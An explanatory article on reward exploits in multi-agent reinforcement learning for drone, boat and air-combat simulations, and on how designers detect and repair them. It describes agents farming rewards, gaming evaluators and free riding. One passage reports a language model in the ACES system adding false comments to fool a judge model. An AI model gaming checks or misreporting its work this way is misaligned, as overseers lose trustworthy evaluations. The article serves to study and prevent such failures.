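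Leskinen's loss penalty has a less obvious problem. A successful mission earns 1,440 points, minus 60 for each boat that the warship destroyed. The formula then divides the result by the number of boats still active. Sinking the warship takes three hits, and a boat that hits it drops out as well. If the warship destroys D of the 24 boats, the final payment is therefore

(1,440 − 60D) / (21 − D).

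The final reward is 68.6 points with no losses and 78 with 11. Each lost boat adds a penalty that lowers the total, but it also reduces the number the total is divided by, and the second effect is larger. If the training software followed the printed formula, this reward gave the boats no incentive to protect one another.

There is no sign that the boats learned to sacrifice themselves. The number destroyed fell during the first 250 of 400 training updates. Still, in tests the warship destroyed an average of 11.4 boats when they used the learned behavior, compared with 7.9 when they were steered by a hand-written controller that always knew where the warship was. Leskinen attributes the difference to unstable training and to the boats' tight formation.

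Two other printed formulas reward the reverse of what the researchers describe. Selmonaj and colleagues wanted to encourage efficient shooting, but their bonus for a kill rises with the share of ammunition the aircraft has already used. *EIA-SEC* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which drones photograph farm fields. Each part of a field scores 0 if a drone is close enough for a good picture and 1 if it isn't, yet the field counts as photographed once its average score is high enough. Under this formula, the drones' pictures could count as up to date because the drones stayed away.

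Both are probably printing errors. But if training software contained a reversed sign like this, agents would quickly find it, because they could benefit from it without doing anything unusual.

### Rewards that make giving up worthwhile

In Hansen and colleagues' combat game, a defender earns 300 points for intercepting the attacker, loses 300 if the attacker reaches its target, and loses only 10 for crashing. The researchers treat a crash as a win for the other drone but don't state whether it ends the episode. If it does, a defender that is likely to fail could lose fewer points by crashing.

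Let p be the probability that the defender loses if it keeps fighting. Leaving aside the smaller rewards for distance and smooth flight, crashing is better if

300(1 − p) − 300p < −10,

which means p is above about 52 percent. The researchers' charts of defenders' win rates cover a range of 25 to 45 percent, so many defenders probably faced worse odds than this. Even so, Hansen and colleagues report no deliberate crashes.

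The same game shows how discounting can discourage an exploit. The defender earns up to 1 point per step for being near the attacker, so it might follow the attacker without ever hitting it. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, following it forever is worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, much less than the 300 for an interception.

The F-16s in Dantas and colleagues' simulation could avoid further penalties in a different way. The learned policy controls only the engagement, and a script handles tasks such as collision avoidance. An episode ends as soon as the script takes over, so the policy can't earn reward for the script's work, unlike the StarCraft teams, which earned reward for what the game's built-in AI did. But the reward for position turns negative when the opponents have the better angle, so a policy in a bad position could stop losing reward by flying so close to another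 aircraft that the script takes over.

The published results don't suggest that this happened. The best policies had short episodes, as a policy that kept giving up would, but their rewards were high rather than near zero.

### Misbehaviour in drone, boat and air-combat studies

The clearest reported case is an aircraft that flies off the map. Selmonaj and colleagues trained a separate policy for escaping opponents. In the standard version, an aircraft could only lose points, including 2 if an opponent shot it down and 5 if it crossed the map's edge, which also destroyed it. The researchers then tried a bonus of 0.1 points for every step the aircraft spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents and flying faster than 600 knots. With this bonus, aircraft left the map more often and survived less well.

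Selmonaj and colleagues explain that an aircraft could collect enough points during an episode to outweigh the penalty for its destruction. This can't be the whole explanation, because an aircraft that stayed on the map would have kept earning. But the bonus can make fast, careless flight more rewarding than slow, safe flight. With their discount factor of 0.95, an aircraft that earns the bonus for n steps and then crosses the edge receives

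0.1 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / (1 − 0.95) − 5 × 0.95ⁿ.

This is positive if n is at least 25, while an aircraft that flies slowly and stays safe receives nothing. The best policy would fly fast and turn back in time, but turning takes space. At 600 knots and the maximum turn rate of 5 degrees per second, an aircraft flies a circle about 7 kilometres across, and the map is only 30 kilometres wide. An aircraft that hasn't yet learned to turn early enough still gains by flying fast. The slower of the two aircraft types could never earn the bonus, because its top speed is exactly 600 knots.

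The researchers kept the version with penalties only, which gave the longest survival times.

Selmonaj and colleagues also suspected free riding. In one test of the fighting policy, each aircraft received its own reward plus half of its teammates' rewards. Teams trained this way performed worst of the three versions tested. The more agile aircraft type earned more than it had with individual rewards, and the other type earned less. The researchers think this suggests "lazy agents", but their evidence is reward curves, which don't show an aircraft standing by while another fought.

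Dantas and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about team rewards. In their early tests, aircraft with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered, so they switched to a reward for the whole team. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings of the resulting policy recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

The two results are compatible because the two teams rewarded different things. Selmonaj and colleagues mainly rewarded kills, which are easy to credit to one aircraft. Dantas and colleagues rewarded good positions, and an aircraft that protects its partner may have to give up a good position of its own. Their early tests were also informal, whereas Selmonaj and colleagues evaluated each version over 1,000 episodes.

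Hansen and colleagues found that defenders overfitted to their current opponents. A defender did best against attackers from about the same stage of training and worse against much earlier or later ones. Sometimes training against older attackers made the defenders more robust. The researchers also mention that the drones flew turbulently unless they lost points for high speeds and fast rotation.

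Leskinen reports no exploit. The boats found and sank a stationary warship in 88 percent of 40 tests, but they never learned to search. They drove in a straight line until the warship came into view, even though they earned points for covering new areas.

This looks more like incomplete learning than an exploit. The boats started 100 metres apart, so all 24 fitted into a strip about 2.3 kilometres wide. Coverage points depended on how many different 1.5-kilometre-wide squares the boats visited, so spreading out would have earned more. The training missions also gave them little reason to search, because they could see about 16 kilometres and the warship was never more than about 19 kilometres to either side of their initial course. The boats succeeded in 5 percent of tests against a moving warship, which they had never faced in training.

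Sandia Lab News' *Teaching drones to play tag* describes two evading drones at Sandia, a US national laboratory, that learned to reach a base by making two pursuers crash into each other. The pursuers followed a simple script that steers towards a target. The designers had asked for the evaders' behaviour, which could otherwise pass for an exploit. The article reports no unwanted behaviour.

Short training runs may partly explain why few exploits have been reported. Leskinen's policy learned from about 3.3 million rounds of decisions, and Dantas and colleagues trained each policy for 500,000 steps. Hansen and colleagues used a billion steps, but box surfing in hide-and-seek appeared only after about 91 billion. Nguyen and colleagues based all their results on a single training run. Researchers may also have fixed faulty rewards without reporting it, as researchers in digital evolution often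 did.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a drone exploiting its reward didn't happen. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In his story, the drone killed its operator for forbidding a strike. After it learned that it would lose points for this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

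News outlets reported this as the result of a real simulation. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running such a simulation.

The story describes a recognisable reward flaw, since the drone gains points for destroyed sites whether or not it has permission to attack them. But training could produce this behaviour only if the simulator included an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy, and if the drone attacked them by chance often enough to learn that doing so earned it more points. Leskinen's simulator, for example, contains boats, a warship, projectiles and a coastline, but no operator.

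### Two drones and one target

Drones could farm reward even in a more ordinary search-and-track mission. In an invented example, two drones have ten minutes to search an area containing six vehicles. When a drone's sensor picks up a vehicle, its software opens a numbered record called a track. The team earns 10 points for each new track.

This reward counts track numbers instead of the vehicles the designers want to count. When a vehicle leaves drone A's sensor area and enters drone B's, B opens a new track and the team earns another 10 points. B can then move aside so that A detects the vehicle again under another new number.

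Suppose the drones need 60 seconds to find each vehicle and 20 seconds to pass one between them. An honest search finds all six vehicles in six minutes and earns 60 points. If the drones stop searching after the first vehicle, they have 540 seconds left for passing it back and forth, and earn

10 × (1 + 540 / 20) = 280.

They could also find all six vehicles before they start passing one of them. That leaves 240 seconds, enough for 12 passes, and earns 180 points in total. The drones therefore earn the most by abandoning the search as soon as they can.

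The simulator knows which vehicle is which, so the designers can pay 10 points only the first time that any drone detects a particular vehicle. This changes the returns as follows:

| Plan | Vehicles found | 10 points per new track | 10 points once per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search honestly | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Find one vehicle and pass it back and forth | 1 | 280 | 10 |
| Find all six, then pass one back and forth | 6 | 180 | 60 |

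With the original reward, designers could have noticed the problem from the number of vehicles found. They can use that number as a mission metric, a measure of real task success that they keep out of the training reward.

Discounting would not have prevented the farming, because from the start, passing a vehicle earns points more often than searching does. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, passing earns a discounted total of 29.9 points and searching earns 11.8.

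The drones would probably learn this exploit in training, because vehicles sometimes cross from one drone's sensor area to another's during a normal search, and each crossing earns 10 points. A lone drone could also earn points repeatedly for the same vehicle by turning its sensor away until its software closed the track and then turning it back, although a second drone makes this faster.

The corrected reward still gives points for finding vehicles but not for following them, which is the other half of the mission, so the drones could ignore each vehicle once they had detected it. The designers could add 0.05 points for every second in which at least one drone follows a given vehicle. If they gave these points to each drone separately instead, both drones could hover over the first vehicle for nine minutes and earn a total of 54 points, even though one drone could follow it alone and earn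 27.

### The most plausible exploits

This ranking is a judgement of how likely each exploit is to appear in an ordinary swarm project, regardless of how much harm it would do. "Drone studies" includes the work on boats and fighter aircraft. "Close analogues" are other agents that learned together in simulation.

| Rank | Exploit | Evidence | On real aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overfitting to scripted or familiar enemies | Observed in drone studies | Works only against enemies that behave as in training |
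| 2 | Reward farming | Observed in close analogues | Carries over |
| 3 | Leaving the map | Observed in drone studies | Flying too far carries over |
| 4 | Free riding | Observed in close analogues | Carries over |
| 5 | Private conventions that confuse a human operator | Conjectured | Carries over between drones that trained together |
| 6 | Ending an episode early to avoid penalties | Conjectured | The habit carries over but no longer saves points |
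| 7 | Contact glitches | Observed in close analogues | Fails |

Overfitting comes first because it requires no mistake in the reward or the physics. Dantas and colleagues warn that their policy might overfit to its predictable opponents. The evaders at Sandia gained a lot by exploiting a predictable opponent, although their designers wanted this. Hansen and colleagues observed overfitting to opponents that were themselves learning, and a fixed script gives an agent even less variety to practise against.

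Reward farming is a more plausible exploit than leaving the map, although no drone study has reported it. Search, tracking and surveillance missions often involve events that can happen repeatedly, and designers must decide which repetitions to reward. Leaving the map is easier to foresee, and a large enough penalty usually prevents it. Selmonaj and colleagues made the penalty large enough that an aircraft that flew out would end with a negative total even if it had already destroyed both its opponents.

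Agents don't always farm a reward when they can. Selmonaj and colleagues also trained a commander, a policy that orders each aircraft to attack or flee. It earned 1 point for a kill and 0.1 for each order that suited the situation. Ten suitable orders were worth as much as a kill, so the commander might have gained by prolonging favourable positions. In the best set-up, however, teams won 63.7 percent of battles with the bonus for suitable orders and 55.9 percent without it.

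Free riding is likely when a large swarm shares one reward, but it's often hard to distinguish from poor learning. Drones that share a policy may be less prone to it, because training can't make one drone contribute less without changing how the others act in the same situation.

Private conventions could become a problem in swarm tasking, where an operator sets goals and constraints for a group of drones and software divides the work among them. Suppose drones that trained together have learned that climbing 10 metres means "take over my search area". The operator sees a drone climb, assumes it has found something and sends its neighbour there for a closer look, which leaves the neighbour's area unsearched. As with the private codes in Hanabi, such a convention is an exploit only if the designers wanted people to understand and direct the swarm.

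An agent would learn to end an episode early only if it expected further losses and could stop them by taking a smaller penalty. Lin and colleagues point out that penalties for each step can dominate the reward in long missions before the drones first succeed. If the penalty were 0.1 points per step and 10 points for a crash that ended the mission, a drone would score higher by crashing than by continuing for more than 100 steps without success.

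Contact glitches come last because many swarm simulators don't calculate contact forces. A drone can't bounce off a wall at an impossible speed if the software treats it as a moving point. Drones in these simulators are more likely to exploit missing physics, for example by turning instantly or flying through one another.

### What would carry over to real aircraft

A trained policy repeats what earned reward in training, even after the reward stops, so a flaw in the reward also affects the real aircraft. The two drones in the tracking example would still pass a vehicle back and forth. Because they would fly normally while doing so, a test of their flying alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

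Exploits of false physics stop working on real aircraft, but they can still cause accidents. Suppose a drone has learned to fly towards a teammate at 15 m/s and reverse at the last moment. In Lin and colleagues' flight model it can do this within one step. A real drone that can brake at 5 m/s² needs

15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

to stop. If the drone begins to brake 20 metres from a teammate that is hovering, it will hit it. Drones that have learned to cross paths under Lourenço and Grilo's most permissive rule could also collide, because nothing in that version punishes them for occupying the same place.

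Software that protects drones in training can hide a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues report almost no collisions, but their simulator used a safety mask that blocked moves leading to an imminent collision. The policy was also penalised for collision risk, so it may have learned to avoid some collisions without the mask. If the mask were removed, the drones would depend entirely on that learned behaviour.

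Learning to end episodes early would be particularly harmful if the habit carried over to real drones. A simulated defender that crashes to avoid a larger penalty gets a fresh start in the next episode, but a real drone with the same habit would destroy itself whenever a loss seemed likely. A simulator also removes an aircraft that flies off the map. Nothing would remove a real drone that had learned to keep flying outwards, so it might leave its permitted airspace or lose radio contact.

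The tests at Sandia show that a strategy learned in simulation against a particular opponent can also work on real aircraft. The evading drones trained in simulation and then beat real pursuers that used the same script. The researchers had studied their quadcopters closely to model them better, but they still found it hard to simulate how a draining battery slows the rotors or how one drone's airflow disturbs another. The real drones also had communication delays that the simulated ones did not. These differences could spoil a trick that depends on precise timing, including a useful one, but they would do little to stop a drone that has learned to stay idle while its teammates work.

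## How can an exploit be found and removed before a trained team is used?

Designers can't tell from a rising reward whether a team is learning its task or exploiting a flaw. In StarCraft, the reward rose while the learning agents were leaving the fighting to the game's own AI. Reward is even harder to interpret when both sides learn. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat reward can mean that both teams are improving evenly or that neither is improving. Baker and colleagues add that rating systems such as Elo, used in chess, show whether a policy beats its predecessors, but not whether it does so with a new strategy or a better version of an old one.

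Reward can also be misleading when drones train against each other. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pursuing drone whose reward rose early in training, when the evading drone couldn't yet fly fast and was becoming predictable, then fell sharply once the evader learned to escape. Someone who saw only the reward might have thought the pursuer had mastered its task and then forgotten it.

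### Watching episodes and measuring behaviour

Watching recordings is the simplest check, and it can reveal exploits that nobody has thought to measure, but it often misses rare ones. If a team uses a trick in 1 percent of episodes, someone who watches 50 random episodes has about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it. They would need to watch 299 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Starting with the episodes that earned the most reward helps, because a successful exploit raises reward.

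A recording can also mislead the viewer. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp objects using people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Similarly, when a swarm is seen only from above, a drone flying over a teammate looks the same as one flying through it.

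Software can measure simple quantities in every episode, such as how far objects move or how long a drone spends outside the map. But these measurements can be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues note that the distance an object moved doesn't indicate its direction. A ramp that a seeker drags to the fort and one that a hider drags away from it can produce the same number. Measuring how long seekers held a box while off the ground would have exposed box surfing, but someone would have had to anticipate surfing to choose that measurement.

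Designers can catch some exploits they didn't predict by listing what they assume will never happen and having the software report every exception. In hide-and-seek, the list might have included ramps outside the arena, bodies that overlap by more than a centimetre, and agents that gain more energy than their own movements supply. The software would then have reported the ramp removal without anyone having to predict it.

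### Measuring the mission separately

A mission metric catches many reward exploits because the agents get no reward for raising it. In StarCraft, the win rate exposed shield farming because teams earned more reward while winning fewer battles. It would not have exposed the teams that handed their units to the game's AI, because those teams did win.

The metric also needs to use different evidence from the reward. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the building game Minecraft and rewarded it for obtaining items. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found that it could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it by clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment. The reward function counted this as success, although the agent couldn't use the item. A metric that required the agent to use the item would have caught this exploit, which a check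 of the inventory alone would have missed.

Even a good metric becomes less reliable when designers use it to choose between policies. If they train 20 teams and keep the one with the highest score, they favor teams that benefit from any flaw in the metric, even though no agent trained on it. Designers can avoid this by evaluating the chosen team on a second set of missions that they didn't use to choose it.

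### Changing the simulator, the opponents or the partners

Designers can test for contact glitches by running the finished policy, without more training, in a physics engine that handles contacts differently. The can that usually flew out of its basket in PhysX rarely did so in MuJoCo with the default settings. If hiders can force a ramp through a wall in one engine but not in the other, the contact code is the likely cause.

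A drop in performance in a second physics engine doesn't prove that a team was using an exploit, because legitimate skills also depend on friction and timing. Testers can compare the team's policy with an older one, from before the suspicious behaviour appeared, by running both in each engine. If both policies do equally badly in the second engine, ordinary differences between the engines are a likely explanation. If only the newer one does badly, the new behaviour probably depends on the first engine.

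A second engine would not expose box surfing if the designers copied the agents' movement action along with everything else.

Tests on real hardware can have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues recount that in 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio, and the signals it amplified from nearby computers stayed stable for the 2 milliseconds the score covered. A longer test, or one in another room, might have exposed this.

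Testing agents with unfamiliar partners reveals private conventions, which Other-Play is meant to prevent, and testing them against unfamiliar opponents reveals overfitting. *AgilePE* (2026) compares three ways of choosing training opponents for two quadcopters, one of which tries to keep the other in view. Each role gets the same amount of training experience in all three, so extra practice can't explain a difference in the results. The researchers also ran one trained pair on two real quadcopters without retraining.

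The table below gives a judgement of which checks would expose some of the exploits in earlier sections.

| Exploit | Watching episodes | Mission metric | Second physics engine | Unfamiliar agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Yes | No, the seekers do find the hiders | Only if the movement action changes too | No |
| Forcing ramps through walls | Yes | No, the hiders do stay hidden | Probably | No |
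| Farming StarCraft shields | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leaving the fight to the game's AI | Yes | No, the team wins | No | No |
| Private code in Hanabi | Hard to notice | No, the score is high | No | Yes, with new partners |
| KataGo's weakness to rings | Not in ordinary games | No, it beats ordinary players | No | Only if the opponent knows the attack |

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

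Ordinary opponents are unlikely to find a weakness like KataGo's. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, therefore trained in a league of main agents and exploiters. Some exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find flaws that the main agents could then learn to correct. These exploiters didn't need to be good at StarCraft in general.

Researchers describe the result of such a search as a policy's exploitability. Let J(π, ρ) be the score of policy π against opponent ρ, and let V be the score that the best possible policy could guarantee against any opponent. In a two-sided game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of π is

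V − min J(π, ρ),

where the minimum is over all possible opponents. Nobody can try them all, so researchers train one opponent to attack π and use its result. This gives a lower limit, because a better attacker might do more damage. A failed attack can therefore mean that the policy is sound or that the attacker needed more training.

Several drone projects now use parts of this approach. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, half of the episodes use the newest frozen opponent and half use a pool of earlier ones. Once a policy scores well enough against the whole opposing pool, the software freezes a copy and adds it to its own side's pool. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains simulated fighter aircraft in four stages. The first two use scripted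 opponents, the third uses self-play, and the fourth uses opponents picked at random from the policies trained in the third.

These pools make training more varied, but their policies learned to play well in general, so they may all share the same blind spot. A method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is closer to AlphaStar's exploiters. It keeps a list of policies for each side, plays them against one another, and uses the results to calculate how often each side should use each policy. It then trains a new policy to beat the other side's mixture, adds it to the list, and repeats. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) adapts PSRO to one quadcopter chasing another, compares it with training against only the latest opponent, and includes flights with real aircraft.

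*UC-PSRO* (2026) applies the method to opposing swarms and reports results for up to 200 agents. A full run at that size has eight rounds and takes about 5 hours on one consumer graphics processor, or less than 40 minutes per round. At that speed, even a small project could train a few attackers against its final policy.

The same work shows how a search for weaknesses can mislead. The researchers first measured a roughly tenfold advantage in exploitability for the swarm trained by self-play. They then realised that a faulty reward had led both policies in the comparison to stay on the defensive and avoid the mission, and that the gap came from small differences in how they defended themselves. The researchers changed how the reward treated mission progress and exposure to risk, and reported a lower figure instead.

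A swarm that never attempts its mission is hard to exploit because it gives an opponent few openings. Suppose a trained attacker can lower one such swarm's score by 0.10 and another's by 0.01. The second is ten times less exploitable, but both are useless. An exploitability score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of mission success. In this case, the share of objectives reached could have been enough.

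### Detecting exploits automatically

People can't watch every episode, so researchers have tried to automate detection. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) covers both reinforcement learning and language models. The evaluator is whatever scores the system's behaviour, such as a reward function. One way to stress-test it is to change something that shouldn't affect the task and see whether the score changes. For example, if hiders lose their advantage when the walls are made slightly stiffer, they may have been relying on a glitch.

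Such detectors usually come with two figures. Recall is the share of real exploits that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how common exploits are. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of exploits and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of honest episodes:

| Episodes with an exploit, out of 10,000 | Exploits found | False alarms | Precision |
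|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

A detector that looks excellent on a test set where half the episodes contain exploits would produce mostly false alarms in a project where exploits are rare. It could still help people choose which episodes to watch.

Results from single agents apply best to exploits one agent could use alone, such as farming a reward or triggering a contact glitch. A detector that tests one policy at a time could miss a private code between partners, because neither partner's behaviour is suspicious on its own. Opponents that are still learning also cause false alarms, since a team's reward can jump when the other side loses a defence it had learned. Freezing the other agents during the test avoids this, but the result then holds only for those agents.

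Agents can also fool an automatic judge. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. In one experiment, the first model added comments claiming that its simple scripts needed advanced skills, and the second copied those claims into its labels. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code. A detector for drones should similarly rely on recorded positions and sensor data rather than on the drones' messages about their progress. Reviewers and warnings also reduced cheating among language-model agents.

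### Repairing the simulator, the reward or the set of actions

Once designers have found an exploit, they can change the simulator, change the reward or make the action impossible. The StarCraft researchers changed the simulator when their agents left the fighting to the game's AI. A penalty for doing this might have been too weak. If a win earned 200 points, for example, the agents would still have gained 150 after a penalty of 50.

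Changing the simulator removes the cause of an exploit for every future policy, provided the designers have identified that cause correctly. It can't help if the unwanted behaviour is physically possible, as when drones pass a vehicle back and forth. Such cases need a different reward, though sometimes a small change is enough. The agent in *Pokémon Red* that stared at water and flowers began to explore once its designer raised the threshold for what counted as a new screen. More general remedies are potential-based shaping for farming and difference rewards for free riding.

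Penalties need more care because agents can weigh them against other rewards. In an invented example, drones earn 10 points for each vehicle they find and must stay inside a permitted area. A road with five vehicles lies just outside it, and a drone needs 20 seconds there to find them all.

| Rule | Result of the trip | What the drones may learn |
|---|---|---|
| One-time penalty of 20 | 50 − 20 = +30 | Leave and stay outside |
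| Penalty of 2 per second | 50 − 40 = +10 | Make short trips outside |
| Penalty of 5 per second | 50 − 100 = −50 | Keep away from the edge |
| Software blocks the exit | No trip | Rely on the software to stop them |

The third rule ends the trips but creates new incentives. Suppose a drone that searches near the edge has a 10 percent chance of being blown outside for 10 seconds and losing 50 points, which is an average loss of 5 points. If it has a 40 percent chance of finding a vehicle there, it gains only 4 points on average, so it does better by leaving the edge unsearched. If the penalty for crashing is 30 points, a drone blown outside near the end of an episode also does better by crashing than by spending 10 seconds flying back.

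Penalties have had side effects in real projects. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, an extra boundary term in the evader's reward slowed its learning, so the pursuer practised against a predictable opponent. A penalty can also be too narrow. In their main hide-and-seek game, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for leaving the play area but not for taking ramps out of it. In a simpler arena, they also penalised both teams for taking an object outside.

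With a hard limit, the software blocks the command to leave, even when the number of vehicles would otherwise make leaving worthwhile. The drones may still come to depend on the limit, as they can on a safety mask, so the real aircraft need the same software.

Hard limits can also change which tactics work. *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025) describes a chase between two teams of three robots at the Georgia Tech Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The policies had learned in a simpler simulation. At the laboratory, safety software kept the robots from colliding. In the laboratory's own simulator, the game ended because the robots couldn't get past one another in tight spaces. On the real robots, the evaders escaped to another corner, where the safety software and the lack of room trapped them and the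 pursuers won.

A limit may even hide a good solution from its designers. The simulated humanoid learned to glide on its hips only after researchers removed a rule that ended each trial when its body dropped too low. Dharna and colleagues explain that without the rule, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor collects penalties that make its good steps look worse. Ending the trial early keeps the learning signal clear, but it also rules out every way of moving close to the ground.

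A reasonable policy is to change the simulator if the behaviour would be impossible in reality, and to change the reward if the behaviour is possible but unwanted. Hard limits are best kept for the few things that must never happen, such as entering forbidden airspace. After each repair, the designers have to train and test the team again, because closing one loophole can make another the most rewarding option.

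### Varying the physics during training

Designers can also make glitches unreliable without finding them first. They vary friction, mass, contact stiffness or delays from one episode to the next, a method called domain randomisation. Suppose a glitch gains a team 200 points if it works and costs 30 points in lost time if it fails. If it works in a share q of the episodes, using it pays only if

200q − 30(1 − q) > 0,

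which means q must be above about 13 percent. A ramp launch that needs one exact contact stiffness would probably fall below this. Box surfing probably wouldn't, because it works over a wide range of weights and friction.

This protection weakens if agents can recognise the conditions they are in. The hide-and-seek players had memory, so a seeker could in principle push a ramp gently and try the launch only if the ramp's reaction looked promising. It would then collect the 200 points in the few episodes where the glitch works and rarely be penalised for a failed launch.

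More variety also lets agents discover more strategies. The hide-and-seek agents went through fewer stages when the arena varied less. Those experiments varied the layout rather than the physics, so they are indirect evidence, but they suggest that variation can help agents find exploits that work in many conditions while discouraging those that work in only a few.

Alternatively, a second agent can choose the disturbances. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a controller for small aircraft against an adversary that tries to destabilise it. The two take turns learning, as in self-play. The paper argues that random disturbances often need a lot of data to produce a robust controller. An adversary can concentrate on the conditions in which the controller does worst, including any in which a learned trick fails.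 But if its disturbances are stronger than any in real flight, the controller may become needlessly cautious.

### Why a clean test can't rule out later exploits

If testers examine 1,000 random episodes and find no exploit, they can be 95 percent confident that exploits occur in fewer than about 0.3 percent of the policy's episodes under those conditions. This estimate does not apply to other policies in the same simulator.

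Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, the dungeon game in which earlier agents had farmed monsters. One standard task is to reach the Oracle, a character somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier learning methods often failed. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with additional rewards based on a language model's judgments of progress in the game, and it succeeded in 40 percent of attempts.

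When the researchers examined the agent's games, they found that it had stayed on the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees every monster on the screen change appearance at each step, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle. The task's software recorded a success because it checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent.

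The flaw already existed when earlier algorithms were tested on this task, but they had not found it. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent did because it explored more deeply and so reached rarer parts of the game. A mission metric based on the same check would also have been wrong, but adding a requirement that the agent be on the Oracle's level would have exposed the trick.

Greater skill doesn't always lead to more exploits. The Minecraft agent that obtained useless items had learned from a broad range of gameplay videos. Another version, which had concentrated on the first few minutes of play, avoided this exploit because it already knew how to make basic tools, which lead to larger rewards later in the game. But this protection depends on the intended behavior earning more reward than the exploit, and designers can't count on that for a flaw they don't know about. They therefore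 need to repeat the tests whenever they switch to a stronger learning method or train for much longer, even if the simulator and the reward stay the same.
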